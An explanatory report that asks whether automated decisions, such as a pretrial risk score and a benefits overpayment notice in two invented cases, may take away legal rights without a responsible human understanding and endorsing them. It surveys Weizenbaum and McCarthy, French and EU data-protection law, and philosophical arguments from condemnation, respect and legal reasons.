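# Should a Machine's Decision Take Away a Person's Rights If No Human Understands or Endorses It?

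## What does the principle say, and where does it come from?

Courts and public authorities increasingly use software to decide matters that judges and officials used to decide themselves, such as whether a suspect is jailed before trial or whether a benefit claimant must repay money. In this report, a machine decision is a software result that determines, formally or in practice, what happens to a person. The principle is that nobody should lose liberty, money, status or another legal right through a machine decision unless a responsible person has understood it and judged it to be right. Computer scientists and lawyers have argued over versions of this principle since the 1970s, and one version has been part of French law since 1978.

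Two invented cases show what is at stake. In the first, Tom Garrick, a 26-year-old roofer, is arrested on suspicion of breaking into a storage unit. Before his first hearing, a clerk enters his age, his past arrests and two missed court dates into a program, which returns a risk score of 8 out of 10, classed as high. The judge, who has forty cases that morning, orders him detained. Garrick spends eleven weeks in jail before any court has decided whether he did it.

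Ruth Amsel works at a seaside hotel from April to September and earns £12,000. Over the winter she earns nothing, truthfully declares no income, and draws unemployment benefit of £230 a fortnight for thirteen fortnights. Software at the benefits agency takes her yearly pay from the tax records and spreads it evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appears to earn about £460 a fortnight even in winter. On those figures she was never entitled to the benefit. The program prints a notice that she owes £2,990, and no official sees it before she does.

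### What it means to lose a right

A legal right is a claim that somebody else, often the state, has a duty to respect and that a court will enforce. Garrick has a right to his liberty until the state shows a lawful ground for taking it. Amsel has a right to the benefit for as long as she meets the conditions in the statute. Taking away a person's right leaves them with less than the law entitles them to, unlike refusing them a favour. If a bank refuses Amsel a loan, for example, it has not taken away a right, because it did not owe her the loan.

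The line is not perfectly clear. A claimant who meets every condition but is refused has lost a right, although no money was taken from her. A bank that refuses loans on grounds of race violates a right not to suffer discrimination, even though nobody has a right to the loan. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018), a study of algorithms in criminal justice, provides a rough proxy. It observes that people usually deal with employers, lenders and insurers voluntarily, whereas their dealings with child protection or welfare authorities are largely or wholly involuntary. Garrick's dealings with the court are also involuntary, since he cannot choose a different one.

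Before an authority takes away a right, the law usually requires more than a correct decision. The authority must tell the person what it proposes, hear their response, leave the decision to somebody with no stake in it and, in most systems, give reasons. Lawyers call this duty procedural fairness, or due process in the United States. Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that it matters because nobody checks most official decisions. The public has to trust that officials have absorbed the rules, and that trust is reasonable only if people can also challenge officials who have not. Amsel got a notice with a sum on it but no hearing before the debt existed, and nothing in the letter would have let her spot the averaging.

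The principle requires something that procedural fairness may not. An agency could send Amsel a full notice, take her written objections and return a page of reasons without a human reading any of it. It is debatable whether that would satisfy the law of procedural fairness, but it would not satisfy the principle, which concerns what some person behind the decision knows and thinks.

### The kinds of system

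Amsel's notice came from written rules. A programmer wrote an instruction to divide yearly pay by 26 and compare the result with her declarations, and anyone who reads that instruction can redo her case by hand and find the mistake. People write every line of such rules, though the rules can run to thousands of lines, too many for any one person to follow.

Garrick's 8 is a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to do something. A committee may have written a points table to produce it, or a statistical procedure may have fitted a formula to old cases. Scantamburlo and colleagues explain that many such systems first compute a score and then compare it with a cut-off. Moving the cut-off trades one kind of mistake for another. If "high risk" began at 6 instead of 8, the court would detain more people who would have fled and also more people who would have turned up. Somebody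 picked the cut-off long before Garrick's arrest, and in doing so picked how many needless detentions to accept for each missed court date avoided. Data can measure that ratio but can't show that it is the right one.

A machine-learned model gets its rules from data. Designers choose which facts will describe a person and which outcomes to predict, and a learning algorithm produces the formula that connects the two. *L'IA du Quotidien peut elle être Éthique?* (Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues, 2018), a French study by statisticians and a lawyer, contrasts this with the statistics that grew out of Ronald Fisher's work in the 1930s. Those older models mainly served to explain, for instance by showing whether a fertiliser raised yields, and many were simple enough to read. The methods that multiplied from the late 1990s, including neural networks, aim almost entirely at good prediction.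 Put crudely, on the study's account, such a program looks for the past situation most like the present one. Garrick's 8 would then mostly reflect earlier defendants whose records resembled his. Error rates in use should stay close to those in testing only if the new cases come from the same population as the test cases, so a model fitted to defendants in one city may have different error rates in another.

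Garrick's judge got an 8, but a language model, a machine-learned model that produces text, could have given her two paragraphs on the risk of flight in the tone of a court order. Those paragraphs would resemble the reasons that procedural fairness calls for, but they may not show how the model produced its output. In *Judging Computation*, a blog post on the history of the idea of machine judgment, Berry (2024) writes that the reasoning of a system like ChatGPT is hard to follow because the data behind it are hidden and the processing is hard to trace.

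These kinds do not divide neatly into clear and opaque ones. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) attribute opacity to a combination of complexity, how much effort developers put into making a system comprehensible, and trade secrecy. They also insist on asking for whom a system is opaque. Even a short points table is opaque to Garrick if the vendor will not show it to him.

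A machine that decides also differs from one that advises. Amsel's software decides, while Garrick's program formally only advises, since the judge signs the order. Scantamburlo and colleagues distinguish a program's output from the "consequential decision" that a human usually makes after consulting it, as when a doctor orders more tests because software has flagged a tumour. *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about a risk score at sentencing, raised the question of how much weight such advice may carry. But the formal arrangement reveals little about who settled the case. If Garrick's judge detains everyone who scores 8 or above and has not opened his file, the program has settled his case as surely as the agency's software settled Amsel's. The definition of a machine decision therefore has to include results that settle a case "in practice".

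Both cases differ from an ordinary bad decision in scale. Orwat and colleagues point out that one official affects a limited number of people, while an automated system applies the same rules, and the same small errors, to everyone it covers. The averaging that produced Amsel's debt would produce a debt for every seasonal worker in the country who claims in the off season.

### The principle and its two readings

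Stated exactly, the principle is this:

> Nobody may lose a legal right through a machine's decision unless a responsible person understands the decision and has concluded, after careful thought, that it is right.

A person takes a considered position when they weigh the case, judge for themselves that the result is right, and accept responsibility for it. Someone who approves the result without doing this is rubber-stamping it. Besse and colleagues, approaching the question from statistics, make much the same two demands. They argue that even a probabilistic decision must belong to a human who takes responsibility for it and can explain it in terms the affected person can follow, as a doctor does for a patient.

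"Nobody should lose a right through a decision that no human understands or endorses" sounds like the same principle but forbids far less, because it allows any decision that somebody either understands or endorses. Let *U* mean that a responsible person understands the decision and *C* that this person has a considered position in its favour. The weak reading forbids a decision only when *U* and *C* are both false, while the strong reading forbids it when either is false. The readings differ in two of the four possible combinations, those in which exactly one of *U* and *C* is true.

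| Understood? | Considered? | Example | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An official who knows the averaging rule checks a claimant's payslips, finds that he worked all winter, and signs the notice | Allows | Allows |
| Yes | No | The agency's staff know exactly how the averaging works, and nobody looks at Amsel's case | Allows | Forbids |
| No | Yes | Garrick's judge reads his file, hears his lawyer and concludes that detention is right, giving weight to an 8 that she cannot account for | Allows | Forbids |
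| No | No | Garrick's judge follows an 8 from a secret formula without opening the file | Forbids | Forbids |

Amsel's row is a problem for the weak reading. Her notice is wrong, and any clerk with her payslips could have seen why, but the weak reading permits it because people at the agency understood the rule. Probably no one drawn to the principle in the first place wants that result. A defender of the weak reading could answer that people understood the rule but nobody understood what it did to Amsel. That is a fair answer, but understanding in this sense requires somebody to look at the individual case, which is most of what the strong reading requires.

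The conscientious judge raises the opposite problem. She did what judges are supposed to do, but her order still fails the strong reading. How serious this is depends on what the score contributed. If she would have detained Garrick without it, he did not lose his liberty *through* a machine decision, and the principle does not apply. If the 8 changed her decision, she jailed him partly because of a number she can neither explain nor defend. Under the strong reading, only that part of her grounds is objectionable, and she can keep the reasoning she did herself. But a judge may be unable to separate the score's influence from her own reasoning.

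An intermediate rule could require only that a human take a considered position on the decision, or only that a human understand it. Both versions appear in legislation, as the French law shows.

### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of what a user typed and repeating them, mostly as questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) recounts that he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with such a simple program. Meanwhile, John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research who worked at Stanford, had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. The question suggests the answer "nothing", and anyone who accepts that answer seems close to accepting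 computers as judges.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers should not make judicial decisions, without trying to identify some piece of knowledge they lack. He granted that they can make such decisions and that some might be correct. But the decisions would still rest, in the words that Berry quotes, "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The longer passage in *Judging Computation* shows that he thought the limits on computers are ultimately matters of "ought". Since nobody knows how to make a computer wise, he thought, nobody should now give one a task that demands wisdom. He also disliked the word "judgment" for what a computer does, which he described as a calculation with only one possible outcome.

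Read strictly, Weizenbaum's position goes further than the principle. He wanted some tasks kept from computers altogether, even if a judge understood the program perfectly and agreed with its result. The principle lets a machine produce the result if a person understands it and stands behind it. A closer source for the principle is Weizenbaum's 1972 remark, which Berry also quotes, that when no human is responsible for a computer's output, there is no basis left on which to challenge it. Amsel faces this problem. She can phone the agency, but the clerk can only repeat the figure on the screen.

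Weizenbaum held that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are models of robust theories. That condition may not help much today. In the traditional method, as Besse and colleagues describe it, a person forms a theory, builds a model from it and tests the model against data, so that others can examine and dispute the model. In machine learning, the model is derived directly from the data, and there may be no theory behind it to consult.

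McCarthy circulated a hostile review of the book, and the two men traded replies in April 1976. McCarthy took one of the book's main points to be that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied ever having said so and wrote that he saw no way to set a bound on a computer's intelligence. He argued that a computer acquires its knowledge through a different experience of the world, so its intelligence must stay alien to a certain range of human affairs. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) offered a counterexample: people who are deaf, mute and blind also experience the world very differently, yet their views of it are surprisingly close to everyone else's. The counterexample seems too weak for his purpose, since such people still have human bodies and human families, and can themselves go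 to jail. His other point has held up better. He wrote that when someone feeds wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the fault lies with the assumptions rather than with rationality. On that view, the remedy for Amsel is to fix the averaging rule, and no human signature is needed.

Neither man said much about judges in these letters, which argued mainly over machine psychotherapy. The principle's present form is closest to one in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, by the Stanford computer scientist Buchanan (1976), who had little patience for the book's tone. He doubted its premise that nobody should ever be treated as less than a whole person, since voting rightly treats people as anonymous units. He also warned that the argument, pushed to extremes, would rank the worst human decision-maker above the best possible program. But he drew from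 it a test of competence that he thought worth keeping, which is that a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. This is recognisably *U* and *C* required of the same person, so an office would fail the test if an engineer understood the model but the manager who signed the letters did not. Buchanan also wanted software to be able to show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, which would make it less dangerous in anyone's hands.

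### The French law of 1978 and what became of it

Two years later, France addressed this worry in its law of 6 January 1978 on data processing, files and liberties. Article 2 prohibited courts from basing any decision that involved assessing human conduct on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. For administrative and private decisions of that kind, it prohibited such processing only as the *sole* basis. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results were invoked against them.

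For courts, the law went beyond even the strong reading. On its plain wording, a French judge could not base Garrick's detention on a personality profile, however well she understood it. For everyone else, the law required only that something besides the machine contribute to the decision, which is closer to the intermediate rule about considered positions. Article 2 would not have covered Amsel's notice, because dividing a salary by 26 doesn't assess anyone's conduct or produce a profile.

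European law adopted the milder prohibition but not the special rule for courts, which remained in French law. Article 15 of the 1995 European data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest *solely* on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, keeps the "solely" test in Article 22 but no longer limits it to evaluations of personal aspects.

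The French provision is now in Article 47 of the same law. The rule for courts is almost unchanged. No judicial decision that involves assessing a person's conduct may be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The rule for other decisions follows the GDPR but makes an exception for individual administrative decisions. An authority may fully automate these if, among other conditions, it tells the person so and keeps enough command of the algorithm to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them. This is the other intermediate rule, which requires understanding but not a considered position. The exception does not cover administrative appeals, so software alone may not decide them.

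An authority could meet all these conditions and still send out many wrong notices. Besse and colleagues complained in 2018 that neither French law nor the GDPR addressed the quality of an automatic decision or its risk of error. They proposed that the law require those who use such software to disclose the risk, much as it might for opinion polls. Amsel's agency would then have had to check how often its notices were mistaken and tell her.

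## Why should taking away a right require a person's judgment?

Suppose the benefits agency measured its errors, as Besse and colleagues proposed, and then fixed its software until the notices were wrong no more often than a careful official's. On McCarthy's view, there would then be nothing wrong with sending them out unread. Philosophers and lawyers have offered four main arguments that there would be, and most of these, if sound, would apply even to a machine as accurate as a person. Some support requiring a person to understand the decision, others support requiring a person to take a considered position on it, and one of them applies only to punishment.

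### Condemnation

Taylor (2023), in *Justice by Algorithm*, compares two hypothetical judges. Judge Judy weighs each case herself and chooses the sentence. Judge Joe enters each defendant's details into a program called ProTRACTOR and always imposes the sentence it recommends. Taylor assumes that ProTRACTOR chooses sentences exactly as well as Judy does, so any objection to Joe's method must rest on something other than the program's accuracy. No such program exists, and Taylor thinks we may be a long way from one, since it would have to weigh premeditation, harm and motive, which may interact in complicated ways.

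Taylor objects that Joe doesn't condemn anybody. He starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between punishment and mere penalties such as parking fines. Both impose a loss on the offender, but punishment also expresses the community's disapproval. This shows victims that the community takes their rights seriously and keeps the law from seeming to condone the crime. The length of a sentence is part of the message, because a judge who gives the maximum implies that the offence was worse than others of its kind.

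Feinberg also thought that the need to condemn helps to justify punishment. Critics reply that a public statement would condemn offenders at far less cost than prison. Taylor doesn't need to settle that dispute. If a court has some other good reason to punish, condemning the offender while passing sentence adds little or no hardship, so even someone who thinks prisons exist only to reduce crime can welcome it. His argument then runs as follows:

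A criminal sentence should express the community's condemnation of the offence, and it does this only if it belongs to somebody entitled to speak for the community. If a judge always follows a program, the sentences do not belong to that judge. They therefore do not express the community's condemnation unless somebody else who speaks for the community controls them.

One objection to the third premise is that Joe chose to follow the program and could stop tomorrow. Taylor answers it by distinguishing two kinds of responsibility. Accountability concerns praise and blame. Intuitions differ on whether Joe deserves blame when a generally reliable program recommends an unjust sentence, and Taylor's argument does not depend on the answer. Attributability concerns whether an act is a person's own, so that they can answer for it. If ProTRACTOR had a racial bias that nobody could have detected in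 advance, we could learn nothing about Joe's values from its biased sentences. We could ask Joe why he handed sentencing over to a program, but it would make no sense to ask him why one burglar got four years and another got two.

To work out who has to be in control, Taylor borrows the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons. People in that debate often point out that a commander's veto is worth little if the commander lacks the time, knowledge or confidence to use it. Taylor considers three versions of this control for sentencing.

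*Judicial control* requires the judge to control each sentence. Joe could still consult ProTRACTOR, but he would have to understand why it recommended a sentence and decide for himself that the sentence was right. Taylor thinks this would be enough for condemnation but doubts that courts can achieve it. The program may be too complex for judges to follow, or a trade secret, and judges who could follow it may still trust it too much. *Human control* would let anyone control the sentences, including the programmers. That is too loose, because a private programmer's disapproval of burglary is not the community's. Taylor therefore settles on *public control*, which requires control by people who act for the political community. A judge qualifies, but so could the members of a public agency who design the program. A private company's staff could qualify only if public bodies kept them to tight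 specifications. The makers of a machine-learned model may not control the sentences in the relevant sense unless they can find out how the model works.

This third version allows Joe's way of sentencing again. Officials at a justice ministry could write ProTRACTOR themselves and make it harsh on burglars because the public despises burglary. Joe could then follow it without opening a file, and on Taylor's account his sentences might still express the community's condemnation, even though nobody had considered any particular burglar. Defenders of machine judges can argue more generally that some human already answers for every result, because people always choose the data, the type of model and where a court uses it.

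Tasioulas offers the best reply in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*. He grants that designers are responsible for the system, but argues that their responsibility is diffuse and is owed to everyone the system affects, whereas a judge answers to one person for one decision. He thinks this direct answerability is valuable in itself, and that litigants can value it even when they lose and believe the ruling is mistaken. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even knowing that the human might make more errors, though she herself would rather have the algorithm. Some offenders' preferences are weak evidence of what is valuable, and Tasioulas leaves open how much accuracy we should give up for it. Still, the ministry's ProTRACTOR lacks direct answerability, and Taylor's principle of public control does not supply it.

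Taylor's argument mainly supports requiring a considered position. Understanding matters because a judge can hardly adopt a recommendation as her own without knowing the reasons for it. The argument covers only punishment, so it doesn't apply to Ruth Amsel's debt or to Tom Garrick's eleven weeks in jail before trial. No court has convicted Garrick, so there is nothing yet to condemn him for. Tasioulas's point about answerability applies more widely, to anyone who loses a case before a judge, though he makes it about courts and not benefits agencies.

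### Reasons the affected person could accept

Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis*, pleaded guilty to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him had a report that included risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, find the case puzzling because Loomis seems to have a legitimate complaint, yet it is hard to say how the scores harmed him. He may well have received the same sentence without them, and he is white, while the program's apparent bias runs against black defendants.

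They start from autonomy, which they understand as people's capacity to work out what matters to them and live accordingly. They argue that respecting autonomy means treating people only in ways they could reasonably endorse, either because the treatment fits their own values or because it reflects fair terms of cooperation. People can't veto a treatment just because they dislike it. A thief may hate going to prison, for example, but still have no reasonable objection to a law against theft.

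Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, turn this into a test with four criteria: reliability, responsibility, stakes and relative burden. They illustrate it with IMPACT, a scoring system for schoolteachers in Washington, DC. The city fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and 5% in 2011. The scores were not very reliable, because much of each score came from pupils' test results, and the American Statistical Association has warned that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in such results. The city also held teachers responsible for things beyond their control, such as their pupils' poverty. The stakes matter because a teacher who objects to being fired over a flawed score might happily accept the same score as private feedback. The burden seems to have fallen hardest on teachers in the poorest neighbourhoods.

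COMPAS also does badly on this test. Researchers associated with its developer put its accuracy at about 68%. Its questionnaire asks how old the defendant was when his parents separated, which he could not have controlled. A judge may use the score when deciding how long he spends in prison.

The affected person also has a claim to understand the decision. Loomis needed to know how the program had produced his scores so that he could decide whether to appeal and on what grounds. He would have a claim to that information even if he could do nothing with it. Rubel and colleagues compare withholding such information to telling a kind lie, which may do no damage but still prevents a person from understanding their own situation. That understanding is especially important when the person is in prison.

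An authority may take away a right only by a procedure that the people subject to it could reasonably endorse. When the stakes are high, people could not reasonably endorse a procedure that is unreliable, holds them responsible for what they cannot control, or hides the grounds of the decision from them. Many machine decisions come from such procedures, so authorities may not use those decisions to take away rights.

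The philosopher John Danaher makes a parallel argument about government. He holds that public decisions are legitimate partly because people can take part in making them and can follow how officials reach them, and that opaque systems reduce both abilities. This would be a problem even if no particular person had a complaint. Few citizens can follow the tax code, but somebody at the tax office can, and a taxpayer's lawyer can question that official. The lawyer would have no such official to question if the system were opaque to everyone.

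One objection is that this argument isn't specific to machines, since a committee can also be unreliable and secretive. Rubel and colleagues agree that the underlying wrong is the same, but reply that machines tend to make it worse. People trust mathematical models too readily and hesitate to criticise what they find hard to understand, and intellectual property law protects software in a way that it doesn't protect a committee's habits.

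That is a fair reply, but it shows a limit of the argument, which may not require a person at all. Suppose a program were accurate, counted only what people had done themselves, and explained its results in plain words. People might reasonably endorse it even if no official read their files.

"Agency laundering", another idea from the same authors, comes closer to requiring a person. They imagine a business owner who wants to replace her older, better-paid staff. She hires a consultant, knowing that he will recommend exactly that, and then points to his report when she lays them off. In general, somebody launders their agency when four things are true:

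- they have the authority to make a decision;
- they hand practical control of it to another person or process;
- they credit the results with virtues such as neutrality or reliability;
- they thereby obscure their own authority over the decision.

On their account, Houston's school district did all of this. It had the power to dismiss teachers, but it deferred to a scoring program and praised the program's rigour, which obscured its own part in the dismissals. They clear the judge in *Loomis* of doing the same. He gave COMPAS some influence and probably assumed it was accurate, but he also explained his sentence by other facts, including Loomis's record under supervision. Wisconsin's Supreme Court then ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, which makes it harder for judges to use the program to obscure their own part in a sentence.

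However, laundering requires concealment. An agency could openly announce that it had chosen to let software decide and that it took full responsibility for the choice. That would not be laundering, but Amsel would still receive a letter that no official had read.

So this argument strongly supports requiring understanding, including by the affected person, but only weakly supports requiring a considered position. It does apply to every right, though, and its requirements get stricter as the stakes rise. Amsel's notice clearly fails the test because the averaging is unreliable and hidden from her, and it burdens seasonal workers for no good reason.

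### Respect

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment in the same way. They call this "role-reversibility". Unlike a program, Garrick's judge could be arrested one day, or her son could, and she would then face the same rules from the other side. That possibility gives her a stake in whether the rules are tolerable, although it doesn't guarantee that she will be kind or even fair.

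Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, also puts shared vulnerability at the centre of her argument. She relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect people deserve simply as persons. In her view, a judge who sentences a man to life in prison owes him more than the correct sentence. Somebody must adopt the judgment as their own, aware of what it will do to his life. An official who only reports a program's result has not done this, even if every expert would agree with the result. Susienka adds that a statistical prediction describes people who resemble the man in certain respects, such as his postcode or what his parents did, rather than the man himself.

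When an official decision will change the course of someone's life, that person is entitled to be recognized as an individual and an equal. To recognize them in this way, somebody must understand what the decision means for them and adopt it as their own judgment. A machine cannot do this, and an official who merely passes on its result has not done it. So in such cases a person must make the judgment or adopt it as their own.

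She also thinks officials lose something when they hand over these decisions. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself may start to ask whether the law should be so harsh. If nobody has to face that question in particular cases, people may stop asking it.

Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, object to framing the issue as one of human dignity. If nothing can reduce a person's inherent worth, AI can't either, so the concept can't measure what AI does to us. But AI can reduce social dignity, the standing that comes with a role. Judges have this standing largely because they give reasons for their decisions, and they lose some of it if they rely on systems whose reasoning nobody can follow.

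Susienka can accept most of this. She claims that the court fails to honour Garrick's worth when a program decides his case, not that his worth shrinks, and Tamez and Symons agree that people can fail to honour the dignity of others. Their distinction is still useful because it is easy to confuse what a court owes the defendant with what the judge stands to lose, which matters much less. Tamez and Symons themselves allow that it might be good if some roles lost their standing, and Garrick would have little to complain about if AI threatened only the prestige of judges.

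A more troubling problem is that human judges often don't give anyone this kind of recognition. Garrick's judge had forty cases that morning. If she barely looked at him, the program did not deprive him of attention he would otherwise have received. Susienka would answer that we should demand better of judges instead of giving up on them. But she would then concede that the right to a human decision, which she defends and the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against, is worth only as much as the attention the human gives. She also doubts that letting a person override the machine would solve the problem, since that person may be reluctant to do so and may be blamed for a system they hardly control. Experiments could test whether reviewers are that reluctant.

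This argument supports requiring a person to take a considered position, but it doesn't require that person to understand much about the machine. A conscientious judge who cannot explain why Garrick got an 8 could still bear the moral weight of detaining him, if she had thought hard about what jail would do to him. The argument also applies beyond punishment, since one of Susienka's examples is an insurer refusing a patient a life-saving treatment. But it covers only grave losses, and Susienka leaves it to public debate to decide which losses are grave. Amsel's debt is a quarter of her yearly pay, which may well be a grave loss for her, though the same sum would not be for the minister in charge of the agency.

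### The right result for the right reason

The last argument is about the ruling itself. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) imagines a creature that knows how patterns of characters recur across a vast body of texts. In its universe, these patterns completely determine what people will write next. After reading the parties' documents, the creature can predict word for word the judgment a human judge would have written. People replace their judges with this "syntax monster", and it rules that one man must pay another ten shillings.

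The man asks why the monster ruled against him. The printed judgment contains excellent reasons, since it is identical to the one a human would have written. But the monster ruled as it did because certain strings of characters tend to follow certain others, not because of those reasons. A Martian physicist who predicted the same judgment from the positions of particles could not answer the man either. Both could explain what made the judgment predictable, but he wanted to know what justified it. Afrouzi adds that the same monster would make a perfectly good economist, because a market forecast needs only correlations.

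A valid ruling must rest on a legal reason, such as a rule or a precedent. A system built on data reaches its results through correlations, whatever text it prints alongside them. A correlation is not a legal reason, so the system's results are not valid rulings.

The first premise is easy to satisfy. Even a dull judge who mechanically applies a bad rule satisfies it, because "there is a rule that says so" is at least the right kind of answer.

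The legal scholar Eugene Volokh takes the opposite view and proposes that we judge a machine by its output. If its opinions persuade a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do, then in principle it may replace the judges. He requires only that the machine give reasons that *support* its result, not the reasons why it reached that result. On this view, if the reasons are good, the losing party has no reason to care where they came from.

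Human judgment can also be inconsistent, as defenders of machines rightly point out. In a book that Tasioulas discusses, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a study of American asylum cases assigned to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. A program with fixed code would at least have treated identical applicants the same way.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that the law often leaves several outcomes open, and in those cases there may be no right answer until the court decides. The outcome is right partly because a defensible process produced it, and a process that decides by legal reasons is easier to defend than one that decides by correlations and adds the reasons later. A person could check each ruling afresh to see whether the reasons justified it. That might fix the problem, but it would make the machine redundant because the person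 would be doing the judge's whole job.

Tasioulas explains why the losing party should care. On his account, the rule of law exists mainly to respect people's capacity to reason about how to act. People can plan around the law only if officials apply the law they announced. He borrows a contrast from Plato's *Laws* between two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves by trial and error and explains nothing, while the other treats free citizens, explains the illness and persuades the patient before prescribing. Even if both prescribe the same medicine, only the second respects the patient's capacity to reason.

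For the same reason, a result that matches the law by luck isn't enough. Tasioulas gives the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. He also discusses Lex Machina, a system that apparently predicts the outcome of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. Such predictions are useful to a company deciding whether to settle, but a court could hardly tell the company that it had lost because of its choice of lawyers. Tasioulas thinks an after-the-fact explanation, which he compares to fool's gold, would not help if the legal reasons in it had no part in producing the decision.

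Afrouzi's second premise is the weakest part of the argument. He holds that every data-driven system, present or future, can only predict from correlations, and he acknowledges that the argument depends on this. But a language model might write out the relevant rule and apply it to the facts step by step before giving a result. If those steps really produced the result, a legal reason seems to have played some part in it. Afrouzi would answer that each step was still only a prediction. Tasioulas's question, whether the legal reason actually brought about the decision, seems better because we could in principle use evidence to answer it. Even if a legal reason did bring about a system's decision, the system would still be unable to answer for that decision as a judge can.

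Human judges' brains also run on processes that don't involve legal rules, but Afrouzi thinks that comparing these processes to a program's statistics confuses two levels. A judge's neurons correspond to the computer's circuits, while the judge's conscious reasoning, which does use rules, corresponds to the program's statistics. He finds juries harder to account for, because they decide serious cases and never explain their decisions. Perhaps each juror at least votes for a reason, but he is not sure that this is enough, and he accepts that he may have to limit his argument to trials without a jury.

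This argument supports requiring both understanding and a considered position, since somebody has to understand the legal ground for a decision and decide because of it. They don't necessarily have to understand the program. Afrouzi argues that even a perfectly transparent correlation would be the wrong basis for a ruling. The argument covers civil rulings as well as punishment, and he would extend it to payment orders that judges copy from software. It doesn't cover programs with written rules, so it doesn't apply to Amsel's notice. Tasioulas's version does, because the agency applied its own rule instead of the one in the statute.

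None of these arguments establishes the strong reading for every right. The argument that applies most widely mainly requires understanding, and the ones that require a considered position cover only some losses. To show that an official must look at Amsel's file, a defender of the principle would have to extend Tasioulas's point about answerability from courts to agencies, or show that losing a quarter of a year's pay is serious enough to require recognition.

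| Argument | Supports understanding? | Supports a considered position? | Which rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemnation | Only as a means to judging | Yes, unless public officials control the program's design | Punishment only |
| Reasons people could accept | Yes, including by the affected person | Weakly | All, more strongly as the stakes rise |
| Respect | Of what the loss means to the person, more than of the machine | Yes | Grave losses, whether or not they are punishments |
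| Right result for the right reason | Yes, of the legal ground | Yes | Civil and criminal rulings, perhaps not jury verdicts |

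## What has to be understood about the machine, and by whom?

Most of these arguments require somebody to understand something, but they don't all require the same thing. Rubel and colleagues want the affected person to know the grounds of the decision, whereas Susienka cares more that the judge grasps what jail will do to him. The principle doesn't specify what the responsible person has to understand. For Tom Garrick's risk score, it could be any of the following:

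- what the output means: whether an 8 is an 80% chance of something, and of what;
- what data went in, and whether they were right;
- how the method turns data into scores;
- why it gave this result in this case, an 8 and not a 3;
- how often it is wrong for people like him.

A person can know one of these without the others. An engineer may know the method perfectly and not know that a clerk typed somebody else's conviction into Garrick's file. A doctor can know how often a blood test is wrong without knowing the chemistry. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) makes a related distinction between general explanations, which describe how a system usually behaves, and specific ones, which account for a single result. Its example is ADELE, a pilot system that helps Italian and Bulgarian judges analyse case law and predict outcomes. Users receive a general explanation,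 but the system cannot explain how it reached a particular prediction.

### A score that anyone can compute

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a useful test case because its arithmetic is public. Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy, developed it to inform judges who decide whether and on what terms to release people before trial. It uses nine facts about a defendant to estimate how likely they are to miss a hearing, to be arrested again and to be arrested again for violence. The short guide *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts use the score, contains the full scoring table.

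Suppose Garrick's county used the PSA instead of the program that gave him an 8. He is 26, and breaking into a storage unit doesn't count as violent. He has one earlier conviction, a misdemeanor for driving on a suspended licence, for which he paid a fine. The records show two missed hearings in the past two years. His old arrests don't count in themselves.

| Fact | Garrick | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
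|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 26 | – | 0 | – |
| Current charge is violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Current charge is violent and he is 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Any earlier conviction | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | None | – | 0 | 0 |
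| Missed hearings in the past two years | Two | 4 | 2 | – |
| Older missed hearings | None | 0 | – | – |
| Earlier jail or prison sentence of 14 days or more | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **5** | **3** | **1** |
| **Final result** | | **5 out of 6** | **3 out of 6** | **No flag** |

The last row comes from conversion tables. For missed hearings, 5 or 6 points become a score of 5. For new arrests, 3 or 4 points become a score of 3. The violence scale produces only a flag, which appears at 4 or more points.

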